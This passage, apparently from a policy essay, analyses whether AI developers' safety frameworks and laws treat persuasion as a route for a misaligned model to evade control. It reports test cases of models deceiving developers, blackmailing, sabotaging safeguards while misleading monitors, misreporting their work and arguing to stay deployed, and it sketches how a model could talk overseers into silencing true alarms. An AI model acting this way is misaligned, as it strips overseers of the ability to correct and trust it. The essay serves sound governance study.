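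Read literally, the definition also requires the model to do all of these things and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. This excludes a model that persuades its developer to keep it running, because such a model doesn't need to copy itself or break any law, and the developer pays for its computing power. OpenAI probably didn't mean every item to be necessary, but it hasn't said which ones are.

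### What OpenAI must do if it finds one of these abilities

OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each research category. If a model has long-range autonomy and is also High or Critical in a tracked category, the company requires a *misalignment safeguards report* explaining how it has protected against the model itself. If such a model can undermine safeguards, the safeguards must withstand whatever the testers discovered. For autonomous replication, the response is to make it a tracked category, but OpenAI doesn't say what finding would lead to this.

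A model whose only outstanding skill was persuasion would therefore trigger neither of the first two responses. But OpenAI said in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, that it was treating the model as High in biology, like other recent models. OpenAI's leading models now usually meet the condition, whether or not they are persuasive.

At the High level, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment for only one of its three tracked categories, cybersecurity, and they cover the large-scale internal use that Stein-Perlman pointed out. For biology and chemistry, it requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, and for AI self-improvement, only security controls. At the Critical level in any of the three, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified good enough protections.

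GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over the cybersecurity clause. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of deploying the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needs these only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous."

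Each side has some support in the framework. OpenAI's description of the cybersecurity risk includes the phrase "in conjunction with", but the list of required safeguards next to it doesn't include that condition. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had followed this part of its policy.

The dispute matters for persuasion because, on OpenAI's reading, whether the company has to guard against the model itself depends on a judgment about the model's long-range autonomy. That judgment should consider social engineering, since the definition of long-range autonomy includes it. But the category has no threshold, so OpenAI has never said how good at tricking people a model would have to be to qualify.

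### Five ways to argue that a misaligned model is safe

When OpenAI writes a misalignment safeguards report, it has to address every plausible known way the model could cause the severe harm. OpenAI lists five claims it could make, and one may be enough for a given route to harm. Persuasion could weaken all five, some more than others.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | How persuasion could weaken it |
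|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out tasks by itself, including the severe harm | People could do the parts that the model can't |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in unfamiliar situations and shows very few signs of deception or scheming | People who trust the model may not report evidence against it |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm | The model could talk someone into changing the instructions |
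| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions | The model could convince them to let an action through |
| System architecture | The model lacks the output channels or persistence it would need | The model could ask a person to act for it |

The oversight claim depends most directly on the model not having persuaded the people who oversee it. OpenAI suggests requiring an agent to get human approval for its actions as one safeguard. To show that oversight works, the company could run studies in which suitably expert users "reliably understand and act on monitor flags" before significant harm occurs.

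Such a study could come close to the persuasion test that critics want if it let the model respond to the monitor's warnings, but OpenAI does not say whether it would. Suppose staff stop 99 of 100 harmful actions when they see only the monitor's warning, but 80 of 100 when the model can argue that the warning is mistaken. A study that never let the model reply would find a failure rate of 1%, when the real rate was 20%.

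OpenAI can also make the oversight claim without relying on anyone's judgment, by having the system block every flagged action. It suggests recording all of an agent's actions in a database that nobody can edit. This record wouldn't stop a model from persuading its current overseers, but it would let colleagues who had never spoken to the model check what it did.

The autonomy claim assumes that a model has to carry out the harm alone. A model that can't manage a project for three months may be able to persuade a capable person to do it. The test of long-range autonomy that OpenAI suggests as evidence would address much of this problem if it included a realistic attempt to get people's help, but not if it consisted only of software tasks.

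Instruction alignment, in which a model does what people tell it, is less safe than it seems because people can change their instructions, and the model may be advising them when they do. For example, an administrator has forbidden an agent to contact outside servers. The agent explains, politely and at length, that the rule is slowing the project down, and the administrator removes it. The agent can now contact outside servers, and cause the harm the rule was there to prevent, without ever having disobeyed an instruction.

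Value alignment depends least on people resisting persuasion. If a model really has good values, it has no reason to manipulate its overseers, however persuasive it is. But the evidence that it has those values may be unreliable. OpenAI proposes to rely partly on reports from users and staff that past models have behaved well, and people who have come to trust a model may not notice or report what it does wrong.

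### Does ordinary conversation count as an output channel?

The architecture claim is that a model "lacks access to output channels" through which it could cause the harm. OpenAI doesn't define "output channel". The safeguards it suggests are limits on internet access, tools, login credentials, system resources and how long the model can retain information. All of these restrict what a model can do to computers or what it can remember.

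A written reply is an output that its reader can act on. In Yudkowsky's games, the person playing the AI could only send text, and sometimes that was enough. If conversation counts as a channel, OpenAI could never use this claim to rule out harm through persuasion by a chatbot, because a chatbot that can't reply is useless. If it doesn't count, OpenAI could truthfully make the claim about a model that talks to an engineer all day. Counting conversation as a channel is better for safety, because OpenAI would then have to address persuasion under one of the other four claims.

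Architecture can still make persuasion less useful by limiting what a model remembers and whom it can contact. OpenAI has loosened some of these limits in its own products. On September 29, 2026, it launched *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and follows up with people by text message, email and Slack.

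The system card describes extensive tests of whether outsiders could manipulate a dot. In one, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails. A third were attacks meant to make the dots reveal private information or misdirect payments, and none worked. Testing whether a dot could manipulate the people it writes to would need almost the same setup, but the card reports no such test for dots. It does report checks on whether dots exceed their permissions, which would catch a dot that emailed strangers without approval. A dot that used an approved conversation to talk its owner into granting wider permissions would be harder to catch.

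OpenAI calls all of these claims and safeguards illustrative, so it could add a persuasion study without rewriting its policy. A strict Safety Advisory Group could demand one, on the grounds that persuading staff is a plausible, known way for a model to get around its safeguards. This is the best argument that the 2025 framework already covers persuasion. But the argument holds only when persuasion leads to harm in a tracked category and someone in the group thinks to ask for the study.

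### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 comes closer to naming the danger. Its definition of harmful manipulation gives influence operations and election interference only as examples, so it is broad enough to include a model that misleads its own overseers. But the framework has no tiers for manipulation, so no test result can put a model over a threshold. Manipulation is also the only one of the document's four risks for which OpenAI does not yet estimate the severity or likelihood of harm.

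Loss of control does have tiers. Besides the usual meaning of the term, OpenAI's definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail in Anthropic's test would probably count as extortion if it happened in real life, but its polite pleas would not. The tiers are:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers push it to.
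- **Tier 2:** The model is roughly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

The deception in Tiers 2 and 3 is mostly hiding, so these tiers would identify a model that hides well but could easily miss one that persuades well. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include acquiring resources "against active countermeasures," which a model might do by persuading people, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

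Each tier also combines deception with skill at long tasks. A customer service model might write mediocre code but be able to convince half of a company's engineers to ignore an alarm. It would probably stay at Tier 1, because it can't do an expert's job and isn't hiding anything. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but these tiers wouldn't show that this model's risk was high.

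The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases," for risks from getting around oversight. That exception could matter for persuasion, because OpenAI's own staff work with models before their release. But OpenAI doesn't say which cases, and it describes all the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

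### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

Astra is the best example so far of what a threshold does in practice. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before and acted without waiting for more certainty. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

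In further tests, Astra turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It released Astra two days later.

OpenAI designed those protections to guard against people using Astra for cyberattacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody authorized. So the threshold led OpenAI to guard against misalignment, which is what critics want a persuasion threshold to do. Whether the same protections would catch persuasion depends largely on what the monitors look for.

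OpenAI had described its internal monitoring on August 18. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

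The 30-minute rule is a good defense against a persuasive model because doubt is enough to stop the model. To keep running, the model would have to make several teams certain that nothing was wrong.

But the rule applies only after a top-priority alert, and successful persuasion may never cause one. The monitors look for unauthorized access, and if a model convinces a manager to approve wider access, that access is authorized. The investigators might still notice if the model misled the manager, since they examine its reasoning as well as its actions. They are less likely to object if the model was very convincing without misleading the manager.

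For customers, OpenAI runs a similar monitor wherever Astra uses tools. According to OpenAI, it looks for signs that the agent is acting outside its user's intended instructions, and it can pause or end a conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue, so the decision is made by the person who has been working with the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards may also flag legitimate work. A user who trusts the agent and has already seen several false alarms will probably let it continue, though the monitor stays on afterwards.

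OpenAI promises this monitoring only when Astra uses tools, and persuasion doesn't require any. The promise doesn't cover conversations in which the model only gives advice.

### The kinds of persuasion that Astra's safeguards might catch

The monitors are more likely to catch agents that deceive strangers to finish a task. OpenAI reports that in the simulated test AISI built after the Mythos 5 incident, Astra invented people to deceive developers and made useful contributions to build up their trust before submitting harmful code.

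Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so the results may not show what it would do to real developers. But to behave like this, an agent has to use tools and exceed its instructions, and those are the signs that OpenAI's monitor checks for.

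Astra has also misled an AI monitor. In one test, OpenAI ordered it to complete a coding task and secretly sabotage the company's safeguards. Astra redirected a request to a system that nobody was monitoring, and described the change as a limited, permitted test. The monitor, which could see everything except the secret order, did not find this suspicious enough to flag. Such failures were very rare when the monitor could see both the model's reasoning and its actions. The research category of undermining safeguards describes this kind of behavior, so OpenAI does test for some of it, even though the category has no threshold.

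OpenAI ran separate tests of how often Astra misleads its users, for example by claiming to have done work that it hadn't. In the coding version of these tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misled users about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI says that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, which is close to the critics' argument. But the tests count how often a model says something misleading without measuring how often people believe it, so a model that lied rarely but always convincingly would do well on them.

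OpenAI also tests for *emotional reliance*, which is relevant to the campaign to keep GPT-4o. It says its models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships, and it simulates long conversations to see whether they do. Astra did better than its predecessor. Again, the score depends on what the model says, so it can't show how attached real users will become. These tests aren't part of the Preparedness assessment, which rates Astra only on the three tracked categories, so a bad score would not have the automatic consequences that the cybersecurity rating had.

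Less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models they succeeded, but did not list Astra's new monitoring of customers' agents among them. That makes sense if hacking is the concern, because both models are much worse at it than Astra, but a model that is worse at hacking isn't necessarily less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does, so a cheaper model could be just as persuasive as Astra while having weaker protections.

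### How far the categories cover each pathway

In the table below, a pathway is *covered* if a category sets a level of ability to influence people in this way, and OpenAI must act when a model reaches that level. A pathway is *partly covered* if the category's wording includes some of it, but the category sets no such level or depends on something else, such as a cyberattack.

| Category | Clause relied on | Recruiting helpers | Obtaining money, computing power or access | Staying deployed | Swaying decisions in a company or government |
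|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy (research) | "successful social engineering attacks when needed" | Partly covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Undermining safeguards (research) | "deception, colluding with oversight models" | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation (research) | "resist shutdown, acquire resources" | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
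| Cybersecurity (tracked) | "automating end-to-end cyber operations" | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biology and chemistry; AI self-improvement (tracked) | No clause on influencing people | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harmful manipulation (governance framework) | "strategic distortion of human behavior" | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
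| Loss of control (governance framework) | "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Not covered |

No category fully covers any pathway, so the critics are right that nothing else in OpenAI's policies measures persuasive ability against a threshold. The policies do partly address it, though, since at least two clauses are relevant to each pathway.

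Obtaining access is the best covered use of persuasion. A model that tricked an employee into revealing a password would be carrying out part of a cyberattack, and the cybersecurity category has defined thresholds. But the tests OpenAI used to rate Astra measure skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a model that got in mainly by fooling people might score too low to reach a threshold. Recruiting helpers fits the category even less well, because its Critical level covers attacks that need no human help.

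OpenAI's categories cover a model's efforts to stay deployed less well than the table suggests. The clause on undermining safeguards depends on deception, and the clause on resisting shutdown implies active opposition. A model that openly argues for its own usefulness, to people who already want to keep it, may neither deceive anyone nor oppose a shutdown. That leaves harmful manipulation, which has no tiers, and the definition of loss of control, whose tiers measure other abilities.

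The least protected pathway is a model swaying decisions made outside OpenAI. A model that persuades OpenAI's leaders to weaken the company's monitoring is undermining its safeguards. But a model that persuades a government to rely on AI systems in its army may not have affected any safeguard on itself, and only the clause on harmful manipulation would apply.

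## Do other developers and the law cover it?

Google DeepMind's safety framework has a threshold for manipulation, and the European Union's code of practice lists it among four risks that developers must assess. But such rules answer the loss-of-control objection only if they require a developer to act when its model might manipulate people, including the developer's staff, for the model's own aims. None clearly does, though several come closer than OpenAI's policies.

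### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a *critical capability level* for manipulation, the company's term for a capability threshold linked to severe harm. A model reaches this level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if severe extra harm could reasonably result.

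Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current text, keeps the same definition. Both versions mark the threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

DeepMind's definition does not require a human to direct the AI. An engineer who decides whether an AI agent may leave its sandbox is making a high-stakes decision, and if she has worked with the agent for months, it has had many chances to influence her. If DeepMind applied its definition to cases like this, it would have the threshold that OpenAI's critics want.

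But DeepMind puts the threshold under misuse, which it defines as harm from "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models". Threat actors are people or groups with bad intentions, and exfiltrated models are stolen ones. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) likewise introduces the threshold as a response to models that people might misuse. It then discusses misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, but does not mention manipulation as a way for a model to do this.

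Google DeepMind also chooses which high-stakes contexts to test. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* focused on areas where its own experts thought severe harm was least unlikely. Its large 2026 manipulation experiment covered public policy, investing and health. These are reasonable places to look for harm to the public, but they don't include an AI company deciding how much to trust its own model.

Google DeepMind has kept manipulation and loss of control apart in its reports on new models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen pages on manipulation in its misuse assessment and a separate section on loss of control.

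### What happens before a model's release

When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, test them and write a *safety case*, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. It can't release the model until the responsible people inside the company accept that argument. OpenAI has no similar constraint for persuasion.

However, DeepMind requires these safeguards only for external deployment. The 2025 version already exempted further development of the model, and version 3.1 explicitly exempts internal deployment too. The framework also requires a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities only before its first external release. DeepMind can test earlier, and it does check intermediate versions for big jumps in ability, but the framework doesn't require it to measure manipulation before its staff start using a model.

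Suppose Google begins using a new model in April to help build its security software, and plans to release the model in July. In June, tests show that the model has crossed the manipulation threshold. The framework would delay the release until DeepMind had adequate safeguards. But crossing that threshold would not require the engineers to change how they use the model, even though they have already been taking its advice about security for two months.

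Some of the safeguards DeepMind suggests are aimed only at users, such as verifying who they are, closing abusive accounts and fixing *jailbreaks* (tricks for making a model ignore its rules). Safety training and monitoring could also help against a model that manipulates people on its own.

DeepMind considers misuse by its own staff and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. A background check might reveal an employee who plans to steal a model, but it won't reveal an honest employee whom a model has talked into a mistake.

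The security rules are more helpful because they protect a model's weights whether or not the model is public. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for manipulation to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds defenses against insiders, such as a dedicated insider-risk team. If a model persuaded an engineer to copy its weights to an outside server, that team might stop her, even if she thought the copying was harmless. These measures would not help if the model only persuaded people to leave it running.

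### Slow harm and social defenses

DeepMind recommends this security level for weapons and hacking as well as manipulation. It recommends stronger security, Levels 3 and 4, only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. DeepMind argues that manipulation doesn't need stronger security because the harm would develop more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

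Both reasons make sense if a gang steals a model and uses it for propaganda, but much less sense if a model tries to persuade its own overseers. Slow harm may be harder to notice, since a team that grants an agent one small extra permission each month may never feel that it has made an important decision. Social defenses also depend on many people seeing the same message. If an engineer talks privately with a coding assistant, journalists won't fact-check what it tells her. Her colleagues could, but only if the company records the conversation and somebody reads it.

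DeepMind never claimed that its reasons applied to this case. It was explaining how much effort to put into preventing theft, and it limited its point about social defenses to large-scale misuse. So its explanation has the same limitation as OpenAI's, but the consequences are smaller because DeepMind kept the threshold.

### A separate threshold for stealth

Google DeepMind deals with misaligned models in another part of the framework. In 2025 it described two levels of *instrumental reasoning*, the ability to work out what would help reach a goal. At the first level, a model might seriously undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions. At the second, it might do so even while people monitored its reasoning. DeepMind called both levels illustrative and attached no firm rules to them.

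Version 3.1 dropped the second level and turned the first into a working threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness *tracked capability level*. Tracked levels cover harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches this level if it knows enough about its surroundings and is good enough at evading basic oversight that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

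Google DeepMind must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-stakes internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful propensities.

This threshold rightly covers a misaligned model working inside the company. But like OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, it is mainly about a model hiding its actions. It would fit a model that secretly switched off a security log better than one that convinced an administrator to switch it off.

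A very persuasive model that was bad at hiding could therefore reach DeepMind's manipulation threshold, which requires no safeguards for internal use, without reaching its stealth threshold, which does require them.

DeepMind could read the stealth threshold more broadly. The administrator is part of the oversight, so talking him out of doing his job might count as getting around that oversight. A member of GovAI, an AI policy research group, complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the definition is "notably vague" and that nobody can tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to hold DeepMind to the threshold, but it would also let the company add a persuasion test without rewriting the definition.

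A more reliable fix would be for DeepMind to require safeguards for high-risk internal uses of any model that crosses the manipulation threshold. It already has this rule for models that accelerate AI research and would only have to extend it.

### Anthropic's policy on misaligned systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has no threshold for persuasion, but it has one for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Of its other three thresholds, two cover chemical and biological weapons and one covers automated research.

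The misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. They must also be moderately able to act autonomously and deceptively, enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly made a later global catastrophe much more likely.

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use a model, including how much they rely on it. This is useful because the threshold could apply to a model that executives consult about every decision, even if the model had never scored well on a persuasion test.

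In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to matter mostly inside large AI companies, where a model could manipulate how its successors are trained and deployed, or the evidence about their safety. A model could do much of this by tampering with data and code. But people decide how to train a new model and when to release it, so a model could also affect the outcome by persuading them. Anthropic expects that the threshold may later apply to governments.

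Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't commit this kind of sabotage. Developers might cite code review, limits on what each model can access, and monitoring, as well as evidence that their models lack "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

Anthropic treats manipulation as something a misaligned model might do, which DeepMind's framework does not clearly do. But Anthropic asks for evidence about whether the model is inclined to manipulate people, while DeepMind tests how well a model can do it. A developer that combined the two approaches would come close to satisfying the critics.

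Anthropic is stricter about models that can automate AI research. It warns that by that stage, AI systems may be doing much of the work behind a company's risk assessments and may be very good at deception and manipulation, so it wants developers to consider carefully whether an AI has manipulated the evidence. This is a practical answer to Mowshowitz's worry that a model could convince its testers it is harmless.

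These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't. It expects to meet the standard for misaligned systems but does not guarantee that it will. It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic would therefore publish an analysis of a model that crosses its misalignment threshold, whereas DeepMind cannot sell a model that crosses its manipulation threshold until the model's safeguards pass a review.

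### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covered *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expected loss of control to come through sabotage. The report left out *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. This was a sensible way to keep the report manageable, but it excluded a likely cause of the attachment that led users to campaign for GPT-4o.

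In February 2026 Anthropic published a longer report with eight specific pathways to catastrophe. In the first seven, a model might:

- deliberately do poor work on a wide range of safety research
- sabotage particular safety research projects
- plant hidden backdoors in code to help later misaligned models
- poison the training data of later models
- copy itself out of the company and operate independently
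- keep running inside the company without permission
- sabotage research at other AI developers

The eighth is "Decision sabotage within major governments". Anthropic used the same heading that month in a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic names interference with government decisions as something a misaligned model might do. OpenAI's categories cover this pathway less than any other. A model that advised a ministry could interfere by giving officials false figures, or by consistently recommending the option that gave AI systems more power. Persuasion would be an obvious method, but the model could also corrupt the information before anyone discussed it.

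The list has no separate pathway for decisions by a company's own executives. Yet an executive who asks a model whether to reduce monitoring is in much the same position as a minister who asks it about defense, and Anthropic already uses its own models heavily.

The evidence in these reports is mostly about whether models have harmful aims and how well they could hide them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't read. Anthropic concluded that the model had no coherent dangerous goals and was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence about it. The company had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had covered up what they did. Anthropic's conclusion is reassuring about the model's aims, but it doesn't estimate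 how often an Anthropic employee would give in if the model tried to persuade her.

The next full report came out in August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it runs to 186 pages and makes its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about automated research and weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient.

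The claim about covert capabilities doesn't rule out harm through persuasion, because persuasion can be open. When Mythos 5 pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, people could read its messages, and a student saw through them. The episode fits the claim that the model is not very good at avoiding detection. But even if Anthropic is right about that, it may still not know how people would respond to a model that openly argued for something they were inclined to accept.

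A critic would press hardest on the claim about threat modeling. If a model could do serious damage by persuading its developer's leadership, a sufficient analysis has to cover that route and what would stop it.

The same report judges that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through use by outsiders than through use inside Anthropic. If this is right, DeepMind exempts the riskier use of a misaligned model, because its manipulation threshold requires no safeguards for internal use. DeepMind seems to accept the general point, since it applies its stealth threshold to high-risk internal uses.

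Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review has its own section, so readers can discount it. But a model that comments on whether its developer has judged its safety correctly can influence the people making that judgment, and the value of its comments depends on how safe the model is, which is what they are trying to assess.

Outside reviewers are a better check, particularly if they haven't worked closely with the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Barnes also analyzed AI persuasion in 2021. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Without independent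 access to evidence, the reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning but would have struggled to detect a misleading account of the facts.

Anthropic tests separately for misuse of its models in influence campaigns. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's November system card, lists malicious influence campaigns under the safety of AI agents and the update on alignment risk under a different heading. So Anthropic studies both persuasion by malicious users and deception by misaligned models, but treats them separately, as DeepMind does.

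### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It had no category for manipulation or loss of control, so it gave less protection against them than OpenAI's policy does.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has made the critics' point more plainly than any other developer. In explaining its choice of tests, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the example of a rogue AI that steals its own weights, and notes that this would require models that can "manipulate humans and hack systems". That puts manipulation next to hacking as an ability a model might need to escape.

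xAI did not carry the connection through into the structure of its later tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has one part on malicious use, one on loss of control and one on *dual-use capabilities*, abilities that can serve good or bad purposes. Harmful manipulation is in the dual-use part, along with weapons and cybersecurity. This is still a better place for it than DeepMind's misuse section, because a high score could be a warning about malicious users, about the model itself or about both. To use it that way, though, xAI would have to consider the manipulation score when it judges the risk of losing control.

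### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The definition emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

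The phrase "high-stakes decision-makers" is important to the objection because it extends the definition beyond propaganda to cases involving a single decision-maker. That could include a minister who relies on a model for advice, or the executive who decides whether to withdraw the model. OpenAI's legal framework borrows the phrase about strategic distortion, but its examples are all coordinated campaigns.

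The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and deception, but not persuasion.

The code therefore links deception to loss of control, but not explicitly persuasion. The word "enabling" also suggests that the drafters thought of manipulation mostly as something a model helps people do. Still, developers could make the connection themselves, because the code lists the capability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" among the possible sources of any serious risk and calls for developers to write scenarios for the risks they identify. A company could write a loss-of-control scenario in which a model persuades its overseers to ignore an alarm.

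The code also asks for measurable risk tiers, based on a model's capabilities, for each of the four named risks. DeepMind's manipulation threshold looks like an attempt to set one. OpenAI's legal framework has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this part of the code. If European regulators insisted on tiers, OpenAI would have to bring back a persuasion threshold, though it could limit it to election interference.

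### California's act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, does not mention persuasion or manipulation as a risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of model behavior, including "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

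Another is committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, including "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying to them. This could cover a model that tricked people into giving it money, but only if the total damage was enormous. A model that defrauded a company of $50,000 to rent a server would be far below that threshold, even though the money might be enough to start an escape.

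The act is more specific about incidents that developers must report to the state. These include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that apply to it, if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

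This clause comes closer to the critics' fear than anything in OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion. It covers a model that deceives its own developer, and the company must report the deception even if nobody has died. It also applies to models the company has never released. But it only requires the company to report deception that has already happened, and it can work only if the company discovers it. It doesn't set a level of ability at which the company must take precautions.

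None of the incidents described earlier clearly meets the definition. Claude Opus 4 threatened its fictional engineer in a test that Anthropic built to bring out such behavior. Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer maintainer rather than its developer. GPT-4o's users campaigned openly, with no sign that the model had deceived OpenAI.

The act also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This partly makes up for DeepMind's exemption of internal use, but a company can still decide for itself whether a model that persuades its overseers has circumvented oversight.

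### If the model tells the truth

Suppose a developer's safety team is using an unreleased model, and an alarm correctly indicates that the model has been tampering with its own tests. The model could persuade the team to turn the alarm off by inventing a technical fault that would explain it. It could also persuade them by saying only true things, such as that the last ten alarms were false and that an investigation would delay an important project by a week.

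| Rule | If the model lies | If the model says only true things |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's manipulation threshold | No safeguards required before release | No safeguards required before release |
| DeepMind's stealth threshold | Probably relevant, as a way around oversight | Unclear |
| Anthropic's misalignment threshold | Relevant, if serious sabotage could follow | Relevant, if Anthropic counts this as manipulation |
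| EU code, loss of control | Relevant, because deception is a listed cause | Relevant only through another cause, such as misalignment |
| EU code, harmful manipulation | Relevant, if the team are high-stakes decision-makers | Relevant on the same condition, because persuasion is a listed method |
| California's reporting duty | Reportable, if it shows a much higher catastrophic risk | Reportable only if selective truth counts as a deceptive technique |

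Lawmakers and developers have good reason to focus on lies. A useful assistant should be able to tell a safety team that an alarm is probably false, and a rule against convincing arguments would make it worse at its job. It is also easier to prove that a statement was false than that a true one gave the wrong impression. But this focus leaves out the situation where a model needs the least skill to persuade, because a team tired of false alarms may ignore a real one without being lied to.

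## If models are tested for alignment and monitored, is a persuasion threshold still needed?

A defender of OpenAI could accept that persuasion might help a misaligned model and still see no need for a persuasion threshold. If a developer keeps harmful aims out of its models and detects any that remain, their persuasiveness matters little. This is the best reply to the critics, and it weakens the case for bringing back the 2023 category. But the reply depends on people acting correctly on test results and alerts, and a misaligned model would have strong reason to persuade those people.

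### The reply

A misaligned model might pursue a harmful goal by hacking, paying people, or persuading them. A threshold for one of these abilities doesn't cover the others, whereas a model without harmful goals won't misuse any of them. Similarly, a monitor can detect a model deleting a security log regardless of how the model got access to it.

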